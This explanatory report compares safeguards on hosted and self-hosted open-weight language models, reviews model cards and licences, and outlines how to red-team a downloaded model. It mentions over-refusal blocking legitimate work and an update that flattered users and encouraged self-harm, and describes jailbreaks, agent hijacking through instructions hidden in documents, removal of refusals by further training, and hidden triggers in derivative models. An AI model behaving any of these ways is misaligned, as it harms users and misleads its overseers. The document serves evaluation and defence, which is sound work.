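# Judging the guardrails of open-weight language models from model cards and red-team tests

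## What protects a hosted model, and what is missing when you run the weights yourself

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its guardrails are whatever makes the model, or the system around it, refuse, block or limit harmful use or behaviour. A commercial chatbot has many guardrails, and the company behind it maintains nearly all of them. People who download a model and run it on their own machines get, by default, only the guardrails that the developer trained into it. To judge how good those are, they can read the developer's published documentation and look at tests in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave.

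### Weights, open weights and open source

To produce text with a language model, a program turns the incoming text into numbers, combines them with billions of numbers stored in the model, and uses the result to pick the next fragment of a word. The stored numbers are called weights. *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (G7 digital and technology ministers, 2026) defines them as the "learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". They hold what the model has learned, including any tendency to decline harmful requests. Nobody can check a model's refusals simply by opening the file, because it contains no list of forbidden topics.

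The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its parameters private and lets customers reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both closed-weight and open-weight models, describes open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The ability to modify the parameters matters a good deal for guardrails.

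Many people call models with downloadable weights open-source, but most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that an open-source AI system must also come with the code its makers used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The G7 ministers sort openness into four tiers. The upper two are called "open source" and require training code. The lower two cover models released with weights and the code to run them, which are called "Open Weights AI" if the licence is open-source and "Weights Available AI" if it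 restricts use. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applies these tiers to 40 downloadable models and places 20 in each of the lower two and none in the upper two.

Someone who has only the weights can watch a model refuse, but cannot read the examples that taught it to refuse or see what its developer filtered out of the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues more generally that people who build on models released without this information may be unable to audit or secure them fully. A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks the terms, but it does not stop the model from answering that person.

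### How capable and how widely used these models are

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. The lag looks somewhat longer for hacking skills. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's tests that summer put two other Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

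Use is harder to count. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, put cumulative downloads by March 2026 at 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that models from one Chinese company, Alibaba, had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The two figures must have been counted differently (*The ATOM Report* follows a selected group of models), and a downloaded model may never be used. Traffic is a closer measure of use. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of the text passing through it rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June. Both figures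 cover only Vercel's customers.

A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published the weights, wherever a given copy runs. Z.ai offers its models both as a hosted service and as a download, and other companies rent out access to weights they did not train. The guardrails on each copy therefore depend on who operates it.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. OpenAI's descriptions of its services show which checks the request may go through. The path described here combines checks from several products, so a given request would not necessarily go through all of them.

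A hosted model can answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement on the safeguards for its Astra model, OpenAI says the model refuses a wider range of requests about hacking from accounts the company considers higher-risk. OpenAI also reserves advanced security work for a small group of approved testers at first.

The next layer is an input filter. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which rates the risk of each request to its GPT-5 model. If the request passes, it reaches the weights, and the model may still refuse it because its developer trained it to. On a set of jailbreak tests for hacking that OpenAI designed itself, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This layer still failed to stop about one request in twelve.

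An output filter can catch some of what other safeguards miss. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back the model's answer while it runs further checks. If the answer fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

Other safeguards work across many requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for suspicious content and behaviour in ChatGPT, and trained staff who read the flagged conversations in context. Context matters because each message may seem harmless while the pattern over a long conversation, or over several, does not. If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company can close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Enforcement is slower for business customers. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk range gets an error and a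 warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to others.

In this sequence, only the trained refusal is a model-level safeguard, meaning it is part of the weights. The account check, both filters, the monitoring and the ban are system-level safeguards, which are outside the weights and rely on the vendor's software and staff.

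### The same request on a self-hosted copy

When a person runs the weights on their own hardware, their request goes directly to the model and its output comes directly back to them. If the model refuses, they can try again as often as the hardware allows, and the developer doesn't find out.

| Safeguard | Vendor's hosted service | Self-hosted copy, as downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Vendor can limit risky accounts | None |
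| Input filter | Classifier rates the request | None |
| Trained refusal | Present | Present until someone alters the weights |
| Output filter | Vendor can hold back an answer | None |
| Usage monitoring | Programs and staff look for patterns | None |
| Ban | Vendor closes the account | No account to close |
| Repair | Vendor changes or withdraws the model for everyone | Each holder replaces its own copy, or does not |

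According to AISI, the right-hand column has gaps because monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The one safeguard that remains may not provide much protection. AISI found its evaluations of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but a small number of repeated attempts got past the refusals. These evaluations tested only hacking skill, so they don't show how the same model responds to, say, a request about self-harm.

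A deployer, the person or organisation that runs an open-weight model and offers it to users, can rebuild much of a hosted model's protection. It can require a login, keep logs and ban people. It can also install a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them. Some guard models are free to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Shieldstral, a small one from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. The deployer has to add these layers itself. This matters when choosing a model, because good results from the developer's hosted service may depend heavily on filters that do not come with the download.

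The protection in the last row of the table, the developer's ability to roll back a faulty release, is the hardest to restore. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A careful deployer can replace a faulty model with a better one, but only after learning of the fault, and the replacement does not change copies running elsewhere.

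That permanence can also be useful. According to AISI, open weights have the benefit that no provider can alter or retire the model a deployer depends on, and private data can stay on the deployer's own systems. Vendors' guardrails also sometimes block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, Hugging Face's investigators found that safeguards on leading closed models blocked their analysis as if it were an attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they used open-weight models to help with the work. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a deployer who can choose its own filters can reduce it to some extent.

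### Two adversaries

Suppose a clinic runs an open-weight model as a chatbot for patients. A hostile patient can attack it only by typing. His main tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The prompt has to get past the clinic's filters as well as the model's own training, and the clinic can lock him out. If the chatbot can also read emails or documents and use tools to act on them, an outsider may attempt agent hijacking, which means hiding hostile instructions in that material for the model to follow. The outsider doesn't need an account, but he too can only supply text.

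Someone who holds the weights can leave out every filter and, with further training, remove the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues write that jailbreaks threaten both open and closed models, but that open-weight models also face tampering.

Much of the disagreement about open models comes from confusing people who hold the weights with people who can only send the model text. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards "are gone" and "effectively meaningless". That is close to right for someone who holds the weights, but not for the patient at the clinic, who cannot switch any safeguards off. Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many requests in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This does not show that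 publishing weights adds no danger, because it concerns people who can only send text, and the argument for caution about publishing weights rests mostly on people who can do more than that.

A deployer's guardrails cannot keep dangerous information in an open-weight model from someone who wants it, because that person can download the same model and run it at home. The clinic's safeguards are still worth having because they protect its patients, records and reputation.

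The clinic also can't entirely ignore previous holders of the weights, because one of them may have altered the copy it downloads. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, made by further training, merging or compression. Casper and colleagues warn that a single contributor to such a long supply chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden triggers. Anyone who installs a derivative therefore needs to know how it was changed.

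### Three ways to judge

Before installing a model, a deployer can rely mainly on two kinds of evidence, model cards and red-team tests. A model card is a document that the developer publishes with a model to describe it, how they evaluated it and its limits. Red-team testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output or take harmful actions, and measure how often it does. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader (a person, a word list or another model) counts as successful. If a grader counted every request that Astra did not refuse as a success, the attack success rate on OpenAI's test would be 8.5%. A stricter grader that counted only answers useful to an attacker might produce a lower rate from the same answers.

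People who judge by documentation treat the model card as the main evidence, and mark a model down if its safeguards are described vaguely or not at all. Those who judge by testing the weights trust measured behaviour more than the developer's description, and want red-team attacks run on the copy that will be deployed. Those who judge by the worst case assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, and ask what it could then do for that person.

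Casper and colleagues call tests on tampered models "necessary" for assessing the risks of modification, and it is hard to see what else could show what someone with the weights could do. The clinic is concerned first with patients, who can only type to the model, and an ordinary red-team test comes closer to measuring that risk. So it might be reasonable both for the clinic to install a model and for a government to wish its developer had never published it.

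## Judging by documentation: what model cards reveal about guardrails and what they leave out

A clinic's only engineer can read the model cards for ten candidate models in a day. To red-team all ten, the clinic would need hardware that can run each model and a tester who knows what to try. Most deployers therefore start with documentation, and a small one may have little else to go on. Model cards are useful partly because they are quick to read, but more because developers know things about their models that are very hard to work out from the finished weights.

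Suppose two models each refuse 95% of requests for help with dangerous biology. One developer removed hazardous biology from the training data, while the other left it in and trained the model to decline. Counting refusals gives the same figure for both, although the second model may give a much more useful answer to a request that slips through. A model card can disclose which approach the developer took. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful material out of the training text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and also trained the models to refuse.

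A model's refusals can also come from another model, because developers sometimes train a new model partly on text that an older one generated, and the new model may then refuse in similar ways. A deployer who learns that three of its ten candidates were trained on text from the same older model has reason to suspect that they share weak spots, which refusal rates alone would not show.

People who judge guardrails by documentation can still find today's model cards inadequate. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticize current cards and propose a better one in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

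### A format older than chatbots

Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a standard document with each trained model, so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. The proposal emphasized reporting results separately for different groups of people. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a later reassessment of the format, lists the nine original headings. They cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors and metrics its developers chose, the training and evaluation data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings or advice. The format predates the chatbots people now try to jailbreak, and none of its headings is about refusing requests.

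Mitchell later moved from Google to Hugging Face, and the platform adopted the format. On Hugging Face, a model card is the README file that accompanies the weights. In its *Model Cards* documentation, the company asks developers to describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how they trained it, the datasets they used and the evaluation results.

Hugging Face also supplies an *Annotated Model Card Template*, which has a section for foreseeable harms and likely failures called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Red-team results would go under "Societal Impact Assessment", an optional section whose suggested questions include whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for risks relating to violence. Hugging Face does not mark the risk section as optional, but Chae and colleagues describe risk sections as optional in practice and often underdeveloped.

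In Hugging Face's user studies, the risk section ranked second among the parts of a model card that people look at first, and writers found it the hardest to write. The template recommends getting help from a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or someone with similar training, but a small team may have nobody like that.

### What 500 popular model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card of some kind. They counted 376 (75.2%) with "safety-specific fields", a term they do not define, and 425 (85%) with an explicit licence. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, a developer's list of things people may not do with its model.

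To measure how much each card covers, the researchers searched for keywords in twelve risk categories from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Information security came up in 288 cards; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in 256; and harmful bias in 183. They found practically no relationship between a model's keyword count and its downloads. Differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01).

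The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. When the researchers grouped cards by the similarity of their text, several groups corresponded to particular developers. A card's length and content seem to depend largely on the habits of the company that wrote it.

These counts are weak evidence about guardrails because the keywords are very broad. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards CBRN risks, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. In its card for the V4 models, published after the survey, DeepSeek praises their "knowledge capabilities". That phrase would have counted in both categories, although the card contains nothing about weapons or hacking safeguards. "Synthetic" counts towards abusive content, so a mention of synthetic training data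 would count there. The figure of 256 is therefore not the number of cards that discuss dangerous weapons.

Even with a well-chosen keyword, a search of the card cannot distinguish "we tested for bias and found little" from "we did not test for bias", and it misses anything the developer put in a separate technical report. Noise in the counts weakens the finding about downloads, because a poor measure of documentation would correlate weakly with popularity even if good documentation did attract users. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed about 32,000 cards and found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Both results could be right, since a usable card might help an obscure model find users without making much difference among the 500 most popular.

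A study of 7,902 Hugging Face projects by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues gives another reason to read a model's card rather than rely on its popularity or performance. Projects that reported evaluations were also much more likely to document risks. But high performers on the platform's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable, so a deployer who shortlists models by score may end up with some of the less informative cards.

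### Warnings without tests, and teachers without names

Chae and colleagues identify two faults that are directly relevant to guardrails. One is that developers make safety statements nobody can check. A card might warn that the model "may generate harmful content", which is true of almost any language model. The reader does not learn which requests produced harmful content, how often, or whether role-play or a long conversation made it more likely. Such a warning may help the developer if something goes wrong, but it gives the clinic no basis for choosing between models.

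The other fault is undisclosed influence from upstream models. A developer can use an existing model to write training examples, train the new model to imitate the existing one's answers (distillation), or have the existing model score the new one's answers during training. Any of these can pass on both how the existing model refuses and what its developer thought a model should refuse. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. A deployer may be unable to tell whether its chosen developer decided how the model should handle, say, questions about overdoses, or copied another company's answer.

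As a remedy, they propose a safety card template for open-weight models. The developer would name every upstream model, including closed ones, state how each was used and whether it affected refusals, and estimate how much of the training data came from it. The developer would also describe each stage of safety training and state whether people or an AI model supplied the feedback.

In the next part of the template, the developer describes how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a paraphrased one, a fictional framing, a conversation that escalates over several turns, and a jailbreak. A sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or a language model graded the answers, naming the model if one was used. The template also has space for known failures and for anything nobody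 tested.

The card applies to only one release, and anyone who publishes a derivative model is supposed to run new safety evaluations. OpenAI has done something like this for a derivative of its own in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which has separate sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions.

A completed template would answer most of the clinic's questions, but it has weaknesses. Chae and colleagues rank provenance above benchmarks and make the section for quantitative benchmarks optional. Several entries on jailbreaks are tick-boxes, and a tick beside "resists role-play jailbreaks" is no easier to check than the vague warnings they criticise. The template has no field for the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, which can change how a model responds. It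 also calls for the most effective way around the safeguards, which a careful developer might have good reason to withhold.

A developer that writes such a card is assessing its own work. Chae and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that all disclosure has the same problem. They argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, the use policy and the licence must agree. This does not help much, since the same company writes all three. Their suggestion of outside audits, checks by the hosting platform and independent benchmarks is more convincing. But then the card's reliability comes from testing, so the best defence of judging models by their documentation depends on the methods of those who judge by testing the weights.

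Others object to the burden on developers. Research on nutrition labels and privacy notices suggests that compulsory disclosure often burdens companies without informing anyone. Chae and colleagues answer that model cards have more technical readers than privacy notices do, and that companies which disclose too little voluntarily may face stricter regulation instead. They also say a template should not overwhelm readers with detail. Their own has eight numbered sections after an introductory one, many with long checklists, so a small developer could fairly complain that they have not followed their own advice. The burden is easier to justify for a model that thousands of organisations will download, because one developer's work saves each of them from investigating the same things.

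### Six questions to ask about a guardrail claim

A deployer does not have to wait for a better template. It can take each guardrail claim in an existing card and ask:

- What did the developer test?
- Which version of the model did it use?
- Which system prompt and filters were in place?
- Who ran the test?
- Who or what graded the answers?
- What was the result?

OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, published in August 2025, is among the more detailed model cards, so it is a good example of how much they can disclose. It covers gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which runs with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

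OpenAI first tested whether the models produce content its policies forbid, using two sets of requests. On the older, more straightforward set, gpt-oss-120b gave a safe answer at least 96.7% of the time in every category. OpenAI says its recent models score too well on this set for it to be informative. The newer set uses more realistic conversations, many with several turns, and the results are much worse.

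| Share of answers graded safe | Older set, 120b | Newer set, 120b | Newer set, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 100% | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Expressed intent to self-harm | 99.5%* | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 99.5%* | 91.0% | 89.9% |

*OpenAI reports one combined figure for these two categories in the older set.

The model had a perfect score for non-violent wrongdoing on the older set, but three in ten of its answers were unsafe on the other. If OpenAI had published only the older results, its statement that the model had passed would have been true but almost useless. The self-harm results matter more for the clinic. When users expressed an intention to self-harm, the larger model gave an unsafe answer in about one conversation in twenty, and the smaller model in about one in nine. These rates come from OpenAI's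 difficult conversations, so they do not predict how often the clinic's patients would get an unsafe answer.

OpenAI then inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its refusal tests. Both models gave safe answers at least 96% of the time in each of four categories. OpenAI probably took the underlying requests from the older, easier set, which would explain why a model scored 97.9% on non-violent crime with a jailbreak but only 69.2% on non-violent wrongdoing in the newer conversations. The result supports the company's claim that the models are fairly robust to *known* jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle an attacker who writes a new one after reading the model's answers.

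The least favourable comparison concerns a guardrail that deployers control, the system message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow it over a conflicting user message, so that a company running the model can set rules its users cannot override. In one test, the system message told the model not to say a phrase unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the phrase anyway. The larger model withheld the phrase 78% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to prevent jailbreaks by putting instructions in the system message, a method the clinic might otherwise have relied on.

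OpenAI calls this test "prompt injection hijacking", but the conflicting instruction comes from the user, so the test does not cover agent hijacking. OpenAI says it trained the models to give content from tools the lowest priority and to resist prompt injection, but it reports no test of instructions arriving through a tool. If the clinic wants its chatbot to read patients' letters, it will have to find or run such a test.

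Some of the most useful parts of the card are warnings that a deployer might miss even after a long red-team test. OpenAI tells deployers not to show users the model's intermediate reasoning without filtering or summarising it, because it did not train the model to keep that text within its safety standards. It says the models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. It also warns that companies may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted services.

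Several of the six questions still have incomplete answers. OpenAI tested the default models itself and used language models to grade the answers against its own policies, but it does not name the grading models. Outside experts reviewed a separate test on a modified copy, but not the refusal and jailbreak tests. For those tests, OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor the system prompt. The models have three settings for how long they reason before answering, and OpenAI does not say which one it used.

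These omissions limit what the scores can show. For example, if the non-violent category of the newer set had 100 conversations, sampling error alone could move the larger model's 69.2% by about nine percentage points either way, more than enough to account for its small lead over the 20b model. OpenAI also gives no over-refusal rate, so the clinic cannot tell how often the model would refuse a patient's innocent question about medication.

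### Two cards with no safety results

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026. It described the larger one, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as the best open-source model available at the time. DeepSeek's Hugging Face card gives results on 24 benchmarks for the base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and on 22 for the finished models. The card also recommends settings for running them, but it contains no information about refusals, jailbreaks or any other safety test.

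DeepSeek (2026) also published a separate document called "Model Card", which has sections on the models' properties, distribution, use and data, but none on evaluation. DeepSeek says it used public and licensed data and tried to remove personal information. It mentions testing the data before training but gives no results.

The entry for "model dependencies" reads "N/A", which presumably means DeepSeek did not build V4 on another company's weights. It does not show whether another model influenced V4 in the ways that concern Chae and colleagues. DeepSeek says its researchers produced question-and-answer pairs for the later stage of training "manually or automatically", but does not explain the automatic method. If a language model wrote some of the answers, V4 could have learned that model's refusals.

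| Guardrail | OpenAI's card for gpt-oss | DeepSeek's two cards for V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Harmful content; no separate result | Personal information; no result |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Tested, with scores | Not mentioned |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Known jailbreaks tested, with scores | Not mentioned |
| System message overrides user | Tested; mostly weaker than o4-mini | Not mentioned |
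| Resistance to agent hijacking | Training described; no tool-based result | Not mentioned |
| Over-refusal | No rate given | Not mentioned |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, so it has at least some refusal behaviour that its developer did not describe. DeepSeek may also have run safety tests that the two cards don't mention. A deployer should search the company's long technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), before concluding that DeepSeek has reported nothing.

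According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a new release replaced the preview on 13 August. A deployer who downloads the newer weights needs documentation for them, even if the name on the April card looks almost the same. NVIDIA describes the new release as ready for commercial use, but that description is not a safety test result. NVIDIA also says that another company developed the model and refers readers to that company's card.

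It helps to sort guardrails into "tested and passed", "tested and not reported" and "not mentioned". The threshold for a pass depends on the use. OpenAI's 95% on expressed intent to self-harm might be acceptable for an office assistant but not for a clinic. A deployer can place a guardrail under "tested and not reported" only if the developer mentions a test without its result, as DeepSeek does for personal information, or if someone else reveals that the test took place. Otherwise, the guardrail ends up under "not mentioned", whether the test had an embarrassing result or nobody ran it.

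How much a deployer should infer from missing results depends on what the developer usually publishes. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all models refuse harmful requests well, and that developers publish refusal scores for 60% of these good models and 20% of the bad ones. Only a third of the models without scores would then be good. If developers instead published scores for just 10% of the good models and 5% of the bad ones, about 49% of the models without scores would be good, so a missing score would barely change the deployer's estimate. This is why missing jailbreak results are more worrying from a company that normally publishes them than from one whose model cards are consistently thin.

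Whatever the reason for the omission, the deployer has no evidence that the guardrail works. The clinic can reject V4, or insist on testing it first, without believing it is unsafe. It could reasonably use a thinly documented model to sort its own stock records but require much more evidence before letting patients talk to it.

### What a licence says about guardrails

Deployers sometimes treat the terms of a licence as evidence of a developer's attitude to safety. An acceptable use policy shows which harms the developer considered. Testers can turn its list of prohibited uses into a list of requests that the model ought to refuse, but the policy is not evidence that the model refuses them.

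The terms may not bind many users either. Chae and colleagues found that 307 of their 500 models used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Some developers publish an acceptable use policy alongside such a licence, but Chae and colleagues argue that this combination is legally weak. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms, and American courts have generally been sceptical of conditions that users could reach only through a link. OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, so the objection seems to apply to it. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is legally weaker still, because the model cards do not mention it.

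Meta instead makes its use policy for Llama 4 part of the licence, which it can terminate if someone breaks the rules. This gives the policy a firmer legal basis, but Meta would still have to find out about the violation. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. Neither measure would affect copies already downloaded.

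The same model can come with different rules depending on how people get it. DeepSeek requires customers of its hosted V4 service to follow its terms of service. For the downloadable weights, its model card lists only the MIT licence as the acceptable use policy. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, wrote a more restrictive licence for its Kimi K3 model, but the restrictions are mainly commercial. A company that rents out access to the model needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the model's name. On harmful use, the licence requires only that people comply with the law.

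None of this shows whether Kimi K3 would refuse a dangerous request. For a deployer, the more relevant clause is probably the disclaimer, in which Moonshot AI provides the model and its output "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. Permissive licences commonly contain similar terms. If the clinic's chatbot harms a patient, the licence is unlikely to shift responsibility to the developer.

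### What the law requires developers to disclose

According to Chae and colleagues, most open-weight models escape the main requirements of two laws that might be expected to force better disclosure, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The EU's code of practice includes a form for this documentation, covering training data, capabilities, limitations and intended use. But the Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can often supply that information. A developer could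 therefore qualify for the exemption with a card that contains nothing about refusals or jailbreaks.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It can be hard to tell from a model card whether a model exceeds that threshold. DeepSeek does not give a total for V4-Pro, but it reports training on more than 32 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 49 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the product of those two numbers by six, which gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below the threshold, but it excludes any later training and is too rough to show whether the model exceeds it. In the template that Chae and colleagues propose, the developer would tick a box for the right range of operations.

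The Open Source Initiative's rules do not allow open-source licences to prohibit particular fields of use. A developer whose licence forbids certain uses may therefore lose the exemption and face more documentation duties than one that permits every use. Moonshot AI's revenue conditions for Kimi K3 might have the same effect.

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Chae and colleagues say that only a few known models, all closed, have passed or are likely to have passed the computing threshold. Even where the duty applies, the clinic could not learn from a published plan for catastrophes how a particular download responds to a patient in distress.

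## Judging by testing: how a red-team test of open weights is run

Without waiting for better disclosure, the clinic's engineer can download a model, send it the messages a distressed patient might send, and read the answers. She needs no permission from the developer, who has no influence over the result.

A vendor can change a hosted model between tests, but a downloaded file stays the same. Another tester can therefore send the same requests to an identical copy, with the same settings, and check whether the refusal rate is about the same. The clinic can also test what no model card is likely to cover, such as its own system prompt, the languages its patients speak and the medicines its doctors prescribe. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, says that anyone who hosts an open-weight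 model themselves will want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

One harmful answer proves that a model can give one, but a run of refusals is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have asked too few questions or asked them too gently. Most of the work in a good test goes into making those explanations unlikely.

Official guidance is only partly helpful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has drafted a guide for developers and deployers called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It sets out three stages: define the objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, then analyse and report the results. But the draft covers only automated benchmarks, and the guidance published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, explicitly excludes red-team testing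 and tests of agents. A tester may learn more from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the agency's test of a Chinese open-weight model in enough detail for others to imitate most of it.

### Who is attacking, and what counts as harm

The engineer should first write down what the hostile patient and the outsider who hides instructions in a letter each know, what they want and how many times they can try.

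*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description a threat model. Its threat model has three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. For the patient, success might mean getting an answer with self-harm instructions that someone could act on. The goals would be requests patients might plausibly make, and the conditions might be that the attacker can send twenty messages per session and can't see the system prompt. Without these details, "the model failed 4% of the time" has no definite meaning.

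Each kind of harm needs its own test result, because developers protect against some much more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An average of the two would not be much use to the clinic, which is far more concerned about overdoses than biological weapons.

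### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

For each harm, the tester writes requests that a well-guarded model should refuse and matches each with a harmless request. If the harmful request asks how much of a medicine would kill someone, the harmless one might ask for the maximum safe dose.

Checking that the harmful requests really are harmful is harder than it sounds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers that request, the test wrongly records a safety failure.

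The harmless twins measure over-refusal. If a test contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives this as the reason its safety index, launched in December, combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones. The index gives refusals more weight because it covers only severe harms that almost everyone condemns.

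A combined score can still mislead. Here are three imaginary models, with refusals counting double in an ordinary average:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Usually gets both right | 95% | 90% | 93 |
| Often gets both wrong | 70% | 60% | 67 |

The model that refuses everything no longer ranks first, but it ties with one that answers some patients. A harmonic mean, which falls to zero when either rate is zero, would put it last. Reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem. Scale AI's *Fortress* does this for a test set in which every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart. One score measures harmful content and the other over-refusal, so readers can decide how much each matters.

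Over-refusal can affect far more people than harmful answers do. If the clinic's chatbot gets 1,000 questions a week and five of them are harmful, a model that refuses 5% of harmless questions will turn away about 50 patients, ten times the number of harmful requests.

### Fixing the settings and checking the set-up

The engineer next records exactly what she is testing. She notes the version of the weights and any compression, since many people run a smaller copy that stores each weight less precisely. She also records the system prompt and the chat template, the set of tokens that mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Finally, she records the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer and how long it can be.

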